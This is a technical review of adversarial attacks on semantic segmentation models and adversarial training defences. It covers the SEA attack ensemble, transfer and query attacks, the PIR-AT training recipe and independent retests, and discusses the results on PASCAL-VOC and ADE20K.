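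The inequality holds because leaving out the false positives can only make the denominator smaller. The right-hand side is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over the K classes and splitting the true positives by image i gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s} \frac{T_s}{N_s} = \sum_{i} \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{s} \frac{T_{s,i}}{N_s} \right)$$

The bound is class-balanced accuracy, and it is a plain sum over images, so an attacker can lower each image's part separately. Every correct pixel of class s adds 1/N_s to the sum, which leads to the balanced loss:

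$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCE\text{-}Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{predicted class} = y] \cdot (-\ln p)$$

A pixel from a class with 1,000 pixels thus counts a hundred times as much as one from a class with 100,000. The attack takes the class sizes from the training set, so it uses no information about the test set.

The bound is somewhat loose, since the class in the earlier worked example has an IoU of 0.5 but a class accuracy of 0.6. The loss also treats all wrong labels the same, although the attacker's choice of wrong label affects mIoU through the false positives.

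### Running the attack and combining the results

In early experiments the optimisation sometimes got stuck whichever loss it used. Yet a larger radius eventually brought accuracy down to zero, so the gradients did carry useful information. SEA therefore starts outside the allowed radius and works inwards, with a schedule that Croce and Hein had already used in their ℓ1 attack. For each loss and each image it spends 300 iterations of APGD:

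1. It runs 90 iterations with a radius of 2ε.
2. It projects the result onto a radius of 1.5ε and runs another 90.
3. It projects again, onto the true radius ε, and runs the last 120.

Croce and colleagues compared this schedule with two constant-radius attacks that also used 300 iterations, either in one run or in three restarts of 100. On a robust model at radii of 8/255 and 12/255, the shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss and the lowest mIoU for all of them. The advantage was largest at 12/255.

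The three runs leave three perturbed versions of each image. For pixel accuracy, SEA picks the version of each image with the lowest accuracy. This doesn't work for mIoU, because changing one image alters the numerator and denominator for whole classes. The 1,449 validation images of PASCAL-VOC allow 3^1449 selections, too many to check, so SEA uses a greedy search. It starts with the loss that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole set, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another version whenever that lowers the mIoU. It repeats this until a full round brings no improvement, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The search takes negligible compute because it needs only stored pixel counts. It can stop at a local optimum, so another selection may give a lower mIoU. SEA's accuracy and mIoU figures for a model generally come from different selections of perturbed images.

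The test also counts background pixels, which researchers often leave out. Croce and colleagues argue that a real attacker could not confine the damage to the objects, so they trained their models with background as an extra class. On ADE20K, which has 150 other classes, this barely changed an ordinary model's accuracy when they left background out of the score (80.2% instead of 80.4%). Including background lowered the accuracy to 75.5%, a difference that matters when comparing these results with others.

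### How much SEA lowers the measured robustness

The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU, in percent, under the two earlier attacks and under SEA. The segmentation architectures are UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone and Segmenter with a ViT-S backbone. The robust models were adversarially trained at 4/255.

| Model (unattacked accuracy / mIoU) | Radius | Accuracy, CosPGD | Accuracy, SegPGD | Accuracy, SEA | mIoU, CosPGD | mIoU, SegPGD | mIoU, SEA |
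|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, ordinary UPerNet (93.4 / 77.2) | 0.25/255 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| | 0.5/255 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| | 1/255 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| PASCAL-VOC, robust UPerNet (92.7 / 75.9) | 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| | 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| | 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
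| ADE20K, robust UPerNet (70.5 / 31.7) | 4/255 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| | 8/255 | 37.6 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| | 12/255 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K, robust Segmenter (69.1 / 28.7) | 4/255 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| | 8/255 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| | 12/255 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks "severely overestimate" robustness. SEA's largest gains over SegPGD, 17.2 points of accuracy and 10.3 of mIoU, come from the robust PASCAL-VOC model at 12/255, three times the radius it was trained for. At the training radius, that model's accuracy is 88.6% under SEA and 88.7% under SegPGD, and its mIoU is 0.1 points higher under SEA. Both differences are within the variation between random seeds. On ADE20K at the same radius, SEA lowers accuracy by 0.4 and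 2.0 points and mIoU by 1.8 and 2.6.

So the claim holds for large radii and for models with little robustness. For example, an ADE20K model trained with a two-step attack from a clean initialization kept 41.1% accuracy at 0.5/255 under SegPGD, but 27.5% under SEA. The claim doesn't hold for robust models at the radius they were trained for, where SegPGD's results were already close to SEA's. Small corrections can still change a comparison. At 4/255 on ADE20K, Segmenter is 1.4 points more accurate than UPerNet under SegPGD, but that lead disappears under SEA.

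SEA and the earlier attacks also differ in more than their losses. SEA runs 900 iterations per image in total, against 300 for each earlier attack. The extra iterations explain only a small part of the gap, since masked cross-entropy alone, with 300 iterations, lowers accuracy to 31.5% at 12/255, which accounts for 13.8 of the 17.2 points. But that run also used APGD and the shrinking radius, while SegPGD and CosPGD used plain PGD with a fixed step size. No code was available for either attack, so the team reimplemented both, tuned the step size at 4/255 and 8/255, and extrapolated it to the other radii, including 12/255. A suboptimal step size may therefore have contributed to the largest gap.

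The best SEA loss depends on the radius. On the robust PASCAL-VOC model, Jensen-Shannon gives the lowest accuracy at 4/255 (88.7%, against 89.2% for masked cross-entropy). The two are about equal at 8/255, and masked cross-entropy is clearly better at 12/255 (31.5% against 38.6%). Croce and colleagues conjecture that at a large radius, misclassified pixels move so far past the decision boundary that they seldom revert, so it is safe to drop them from the loss. At a small radius, many misclassified pixels stay near the boundary and still need some weight. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 cases.

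Combining the losses makes the attack stronger. At 8/255, the best single loss reduces this model to 73.9% accuracy and 38.4% mIoU, and the full ensemble reduces it to 71.7% and 34.6%. Jensen-Shannon and the balanced loss together already reduce mIoU to 34.7%, so the third run barely lowers it further.

SEA's results are stable. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.3 points for accuracy and 0.4 for mIoU. Going from 50 to 300 iterations lowers the scores substantially, but going from 300 to 500 lowers them by only about 0.1 points at 8/255 and 12/255. Running SEA for more iterations would therefore make little difference, though a different kind of attack might still lower the scores further.

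SEA also compared well with ALMA prox, an attack by Jérôme Rony and colleagues that instead looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. On 160 PASCAL-VOC images and a robust model, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images at a radius of 32/255, while APGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on all of them. The two attacks performed about equally on an ordinary model.

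### Attacks that don't use the model's gradients

All three SEA losses need the target model's gradients, and SEA has no black-box attack (one that works without access to the model's internals) like AutoAttack's Square Attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless without removing the harmful perturbations. They left designing a black-box attack to future work, and add that gradient masking is rarely a problem in adversarially trained models.

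As a partial check, they computed perturbations on less robust Segmenter models and applied them to the robust Segmenter on ADE20K. If the robust model's apparent robustness came only from masked gradients, these perturbations might lower its accuracy more than SEA does. At 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary model left accuracy at 68.6% and those from an adversarially trained one at 63.1%, compared with 33.3% under SEA. However, the source models had the same architecture as the target, and the attack was not designed to transfer.

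Later attacks transfer much better. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacks the features inside a source network instead of its output. Its loss pushes the perturbed image's features away from the original's, and also makes regions with similar features, such as two cars, less similar to each other. With a radius of 8/255, perturbations computed on a PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation model, cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 on PASCAL-VOC from 82.9% to 16.8%. SegPGD perturbations from the same source left it at 59.0%. Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers was weaker. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the mIoU of a Mask2Former fell from 68.2% to 47.3%.

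Transfer attacks mostly had a modest effect on adversarially trained models. Park and colleagues lowered mIoU by less than 8 points in 12 of 16 combinations of source and target model, although the largest drop was 24.5 points. One target, a PSPNet trained with an earlier method called DDC-AT, kept at least 66.1% mIoU at a radius of 8/255. SEA reduces a PSPNet trained with the same method to 0.0% at half that radius. A model can evidently withstand good transfer attacks and still have no robustness to an attacker who knows its weights, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

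*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes several copies of the image at each step, blanks out everything in each copy except random rectangles, and combines the gradients so that the perturbation depends less on how the source model uses context. On average, it lowered mIoU by 8.55 points more than the best earlier transfer attack. Adversarial training weakened the attack only slightly, and a DeepLabV3+ trained that way still fell below 40% mIoU. Neither team tested the robust models from the SEA paper.

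A query attack, which sends inputs to the target model and observes its outputs, would be closer to Square Attack. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses only the predicted labels and chooses which pixels to change, class by class, through reinforcement learning. With fewer than 1,000 queries per image on average, it cut a PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 79.3% to 5.7% by altering 3.5% of the pixels. The mIoU of SETR, a transformer, fell from 78.0% to 48.1%. Because the attack can set a pixel to any extreme colour, it does not measure robustness within an ℓ∞ radius. According to the paper, label-only attacks on segmentation that stay within such a radius have only recently begun to appear.

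### SemSegBench

The largest robustness benchmark for segmentation does not use SEA. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), whose contact author Agnihotri co-invented CosPGD, covers 76 segmentation models, nearly all without adversarial training. The team used PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 iterations each, citing earlier work that found this enough to compare models. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 almost every model failed completely, so the results could not show which designs were more robust. SegPGD already reduces an ordinary UPerNet to 12.9% accuracy at 1/255, so a radius below that would probably have separated the models better. Under ℓ2 attacks the models did differ, and those with higher mIoU on unmodified images tended to be more robust.

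A stronger attack would change little for models this fragile. It matters for adversarially trained models, but for those SemSegBench only quotes published figures, including SEA's 34.6% mIoU for the robust PASCAL-VOC UPerNet at 8/255. SemSegBench also gives SEA's budget as 100 iterations, but it is 300 per loss. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) is an independent retest that does run SEA's losses.

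A short attack can make a model look more robust than it is, as happened with Mask2Former in the benchmark. Mask2Former doesn't provide a separate loss for each pixel, so the team could attack it only with plain PGD, and after 20 iterations it looked slightly more robust than the other models. They then attacked it on ADE20K with 40 iterations at only 2/255. Its mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a SegFormer under the same attack, and they concluded that Mask2Former was harder to attack, not more robust.

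## Training robust segmentation models from robust classifiers

Croce and colleagues also ran SEA on segmentation models that other teams had trained for robustness. On PASCAL-VOC, with perturbations of 2/255, it reduced the pixel accuracy of a model trained with DDC-AT, the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation, to 0.2%. Their own method, PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), initializes the backbone from a robust ImageNet classifier.

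### Why earlier defences failed

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) introduces DDC-AT, a method for training models that resist attacks and stay accurate on unmodified images. It trains on batches that are half clean and half adversarial, and splits the pixels between branches of the network. A mask branch predicts which clean pixels would change label under attack. An auxiliary branch handles those pixels, while the main branch handles the remaining clean pixels and every pixel of the attacked images. Pixels move from the auxiliary branch to the main branch as they become more stable, and after training the developer keeps only the main branch.

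The resulting model looked robust under short attacks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* quotes an mIoU of 25.4% for a DDC-AT PSPNet after ten iterations of SegPGD at 8/255, against 1.9% for an undefended one. Croce and colleagues reduced the mIoU to 1.3% with 300 iterations of the same attack. Running an existing attack for longer was therefore enough to show that the model was not robust, and SEA only removed the last few points. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, had already found that 100 iterations bring an earlier adversarially trained PSPNet close to zero mIoU on Cityscapes.

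Gu and colleagues' defence, SegPGD-AT, uses the SegPGD attack during training but still trains on batches in which half the images are clean. They reported an mIoU of 17.0% on PASCAL-VOC at 8/255 for a PSPNet trained with seven attack steps. However, they measured this with only 100 iterations of SegPGD and did not release the model.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity identified the use of clean images in training as one likely cause of these failures. They used Gu and colleagues' code to train models on batches of half clean and half attacked images, and again on attacked images only. Under 8/255 attacks on PASCAL-VOC, PSPNet's accuracy was 0.2% with half-clean training and 46.2% with attacked images only. On Cityscapes the figures were 0.0% and 69.8%, and DeepLabv3's results were similar. The half-clean models withstood perturbations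 only up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary models.

These retrained models differ from the originals. The half-clean SegPGD-AT PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 51.6% on PASCAL-VOC, while Gu and colleagues reported 74.5%. Halmosi and colleagues' simpler evaluation procedure seems to explain only part of the gap, since the released DDC-AT model lost about 8 points under it. The retest therefore casts doubt on the published 17.0% but does not disprove it.

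Training only on attacked images didn't give a useful model either. A PSPNet trained this way had a clean mIoU of 23.3% on PASCAL-VOC, and the attacks reduced it to 5.9%. Because background makes up 74% of the pixels in that validation set, a model that labelled everything as background would have 74% accuracy and an mIoU of about 3.5% (0.74 for one class out of 21), and no attack could lower either number. On foreground pixels alone, the PSPNet kept 9.1% accuracy under attack.

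### The PIR-AT recipe

Apart from its starting point, PIR-AT is standard adversarial training:

1. Use an ImageNet classifier that is robust to ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 as the backbone, in place of the usual non-robust one.
2. Attach a decoder with random weights, with background as one of its classes.
3. For each batch, attack the current model with two or five steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, at a radius of 4/255.
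4. Update the model on the attacked images only, then go on to the next batch.

The UPerNet models use ConvNeXt backbones with the convolutional stem, and Segmenter uses a ViT-S. These backbones all come from Singh and colleagues' robust classifiers. The PSPNet uses an older robust ResNet-50, which has 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 49.5% for the ConvNeXt-T.

Croce and colleagues also tried the SEA losses in training, but they brought no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this from the Jensen-Shannon loss, because its gradient almost vanishes on confidently wrong pixels, which training most needs to correct. This explains why the loss is bad for updating the weights, but not why it wouldn't help to compute the perturbations with a SEA loss and update the weights with cross-entropy, roughly as Gu and colleagues did with SegPGD.

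### Robust against clean initialization

Croce and colleagues trained the same architectures from clean and robust classifiers to measure the effect of the starting point. The last two columns each give percentages without an attack, under SEA at 4/255 and under SEA at 8/255, in that order.

| Model | Initialization | Epochs | Attack steps | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, UPerNet | clean | 50 | 2 | 93.4 / 2.6 / 0.0 | 77.4 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
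| | robust | 50 | 2 | 92.9 / 86.7 / 50.2 | 75.9 / 60.8 / 21.0 |
| | clean | 300 | 2 | 93.1 / 86.5 / 44.1 | 76.3 / 59.6 / 16.6 |
| | clean | 50 | 5 | 91.9 / 86.7 / 65.3 | 73.1 / 59.0 / 28.2 |
| | robust | 50 | 5 | 92.7 / 88.6 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 64.9 / 34.6 |
| | clean | 300 | 5 | 92.8 / 88.6 / 71.5 | 75.5 / 64.8 / 35.1 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | clean | 128 | 2 | 73.4 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 36.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| | robust | 128 | 2 | 72.0 / 45.9 / 5.9 | 34.7 / 15.1 / 1.9 |
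| | robust | 32 | 5 | 68.8 / 56.2 / 30.6 | 25.2 / 13.7 / 5.0 |
| | clean | 128 | 5 | 68.0 / 52.2 / 24.6 | 26.1 / 12.8 / 3.3 |
| | robust | 128 | 5 | 70.5 / 55.5 / 26.4 | 31.7 / 17.2 / 4.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | robust | 32 | 5 | 68.1 / 55.5 / 34.2 | 26.0 / 14.2 / 5.3 |
| | clean | 128 | 5 | 67.7 / 49.0 / 25.1 | 26.8 / 11.1 / 3.1 |
| | robust | 128 | 5 | 69.1 / 55.3 / 33.3 | 28.7 / 14.9 / 5.3 |

Half-clean batches were not the only problem, since the first PASCAL-VOC run used only attacked images and still had just 2.6% accuracy at 4/255. That run started from a clean classifier and trained for 50 epochs with two attack steps. Starting from a robust classifier instead raised accuracy to 86.7%. With the clean classifier, accuracy also rose to 86.7% when training used five attack steps for 50 epochs, and to 86.5% when it used two steps for 300 epochs.

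On ImageNet, 50 epochs with two attack steps are enough to make a clean classifier robust. Croce and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder attack problem in segmentation. The amount of training probably matters too, because a network that starts with no robustness has little time to acquire any on PASCAL-VOC. Their training set has 8,498 images, so 50 epochs cover about 425,000 images, less than half of one ImageNet epoch.

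With five steps and 300 epochs, the clean start matched the robust start's accuracy at 4/255, and its mIoU was only 0.1 points lower. At 8/255 its mIoU was half a point higher, but at 12/255 the robust start was still ahead by 4.4 points of accuracy. On PASCAL-VOC, starting from a robust classifier therefore mostly shortens training and does little to improve the performance the model can eventually reach.

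It's less clear whether a clean start would also catch up on ADE20K, because neither start was trained for more than 128 epochs there. At that length, the robust start led by 3.3 points of accuracy and 4.4 of mIoU for UPerNet, and by 6.3 and 3.8 for Segmenter. After 32 epochs, the robust start already beat 128 epochs from a clean start under attack, though its mIoU without attack was slightly lower. Training for 128 epochs instead raised UPerNet's mIoU from 25.2% to 31.7% without attack and from 13.7% to 17.2% at 4/255. Accuracy under attack didn't improve, so the extra epochs seem to have helped mainly with the rarer classes.

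Croce and colleagues write that their models gain robustness with little loss of clean performance. This is true on PASCAL-VOC, where the robust UPerNet is less than one point of accuracy below an ordinary one. The loss is larger on ADE20K, where an ordinary UPerNet has 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU, about 5 and 9 points more than the robust model.

PIR-AT also worked on the architecture that DDC-AT had used. A PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 kept 81.5% accuracy at 4/255 and 50.6% at 8/255, where the DDC-AT version had 0.0%. The PIR-AT model's clean mIoU was 68.9%, 7 points below DDC-AT's. The two models differ in the batches, the number of attack steps and the initialization, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

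A robust backbone may help little unless the whole model is then trained adversarially. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares backbones from several self-supervised methods with a supervised one, and reports no strong correlation between their robustness on ImageNet and their performance in segmentation. Attacks cut segmentation scores by 74 to 84% whatever the pre-training method. According to the paper, this suggests that the attacks mostly exploit the segmentation module. In PIR-AT, that module starts from random weights and becomes robust during training.

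### What the saving leaves out

The advertised reduction in training of up to six times comes from PASCAL-VOC, where training falls from 300 epochs to 50. On ADE20K it falls from 128 epochs to 32, a factor of four. Neither figure includes training the robust classifier.

Training the robust ConvNeXt-T classifier took 900 forward-backward passes for each of more than a million images. The longest segmentation run in the table, with five steps and 300 epochs, takes 1,800 passes for each of 8,498 images, or about 15 million in total. That is roughly a sixtieth of the classifier's total, although each pass takes far more compute because the images have about 4.5 times as many pixels and also go through a decoder. A developer who had to train the classifier first might save no compute on a single segmentation model.

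Croce and colleagues reply that robust classifiers are already public, so they didn't have to pre-train one themselves, and that nearly everyone in segmentation starts from a pre-trained classifier anyway. The same classifier can also be used for several datasets, as it was here. They add that a classifier that takes less compute to train may be enough. Their UPerNet with the larger ConvNeXt-S started from a classifier with only 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training and reached 89.1% accuracy at 4/255, slightly above the ConvNeXt-T model. Since the backbone is also bigger, this doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter pre-training.

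The reply holds as long as someone has published a suitable robust classifier. Segmenter usually starts from a classifier trained on 384 by 384 pixel images, but no robust one was available at that resolution, so the team had to use one trained at 224 by 224.

### The retest by Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity

Halmosi and colleagues also tested two of the released PIR-AT models, the PASCAL-VOC UPerNets with ConvNeXt-T (tiny) and ConvNeXt-S (small) backbones. They ran ten attacks at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four came from SEA, and two were the team's own variants of PGD, which use the Adam optimizer to adapt the step size. The other four, including ALMA prox, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and the team clipped the resulting perturbations to the allowed radius.

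| Percent at 8/255 | Tiny, Croce and colleagues | Tiny, retest | Small, Croce and colleagues | Small, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 71.7 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| mIoU | 34.6 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.7 |
| Image-wise mIoU | – | 13.2 | – | 12.9 |
| Accuracy on foreground pixels | – | 53.0 | – | 55.5 |

The retest's pixel accuracies are within half a point of the originals, but its mIoU is 2 to 4 points lower. Croce and colleagues had resized each image to a square and attacked a central crop. For the retest, Halmosi and colleagues kept the proportions and attacked the whole image. They also used the first version of SEA, which had four losses and lacked the one that now targets mIoU. Combining the current SEA with their other attacks might therefore lower the mIoU further.

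Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that labelled every pixel as background would get 74%, which is higher than 71.8%. The mIoU of nearly 33% is more informative, since the all-background model would get only 3.5%. The attacked models still label more than half of the foreground pixels correctly.

Halmosi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that even these models are not significantly robust, because their image-wise mIoU was low under attack. This measure averages the IoU over the classes within each image and then over the images, so small objects count as much as large ones. If one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100, and an attack erases only the small one from the prediction, the ordinary IoU for birds is still 99%, but the average over the two images is 50%. The attacks cut the tiny model's image-wise mIoU from 74.1% on unmodified images to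 13.2%.

The team's explanation is that the models are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example images, the attacks erase small birds completely but leave more of a large one. They also found that the per-image scores had a similar distribution to those of the all-adversarial SegPGD-AT model, whose ordinary mIoU under attack was only about 6%.

Small objects can't account for the whole drop, though. Two of the ten attacks left the tiny model's accuracy at 92.4%, close to its 92.8% without an attack, and its ordinary mIoU at 69.1%. But image-wise mIoU was at most 20.0% under all ten attacks. If an attack erased a small object and left the rest of the image intact, the image would still score nearly 50% from the background alone.

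Stray pixels could explain this gap. The paper's formula gives an IoU of zero to any class that appears in the prediction but not in the image. The high scores on unmodified images imply that the average skips classes absent from both the prediction and the image. In a perfectly labelled image of one bird, three wrong pixels from three other classes would therefore lower the score from 100% to 40%. The gap could also come from a difference in how the team scored clean and attacked images. Either way, the fall to 13% is weak evidence of how many small objects the attacks erase.

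Halmosi and colleagues also describe all the models as trained at a radius of about 8/255, but Croce and colleagues trained theirs at 4/255, so the retest used twice the training radius. In the original results, the tiny model's ordinary mIoU falls by nearly half when the radius increases from 4/255 to 8/255. Its image-wise mIoU at the training radius is unknown.

### Training methods since 2024

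Later work has sought better training attacks. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed EroSeg-AT in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. Its attack first targets pixels that the model labels correctly but with confidence below 0.8. This threshold rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so that the damage spreads from uncertain pixels to stable ones. The attack also gives foreground pixels more weight than background pixels (0.7 against 0.3).

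With seven attack steps in training, a DeepLabV3 trained with EroSeg-AT on PASCAL-VOC had an mIoU of 26.6% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Training with plain PGD gave 25.1%, and RP-PGD, a 2025 method that emphasises object regions and boundaries, gave 26.0%. The gain in clean mIoU was larger, with 71.5% for EroSeg-AT, compared with 65.8% for plain PGD and 69.3% for RP-PGD.

Song and colleagues tested robustness with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with 10 and 20 steps of PGD, but they did not use SEA or compare their models with PIR-AT. Their figures would probably be lower under a stronger test. Doubling the PGD steps from 10 to 20 cut the DeepLabV3's mIoU from 39.9% to 26.6%, so the attack was still far from its limit. Another reason is that their training objective adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much like the half-clean batches that left earlier models without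 robustness.

The published results for EroSeg-AT and PIR-AT can't be compared directly. On PASCAL-VOC at 8/255, EroSeg-AT's best PSPNet has an mIoU of 21.9%, and the PIR-AT PSPNet has 11.2%. The first figure comes from 20 steps of PGD and the second from 900 iterations of SEA, and the PIR-AT model was trained at 4/255.
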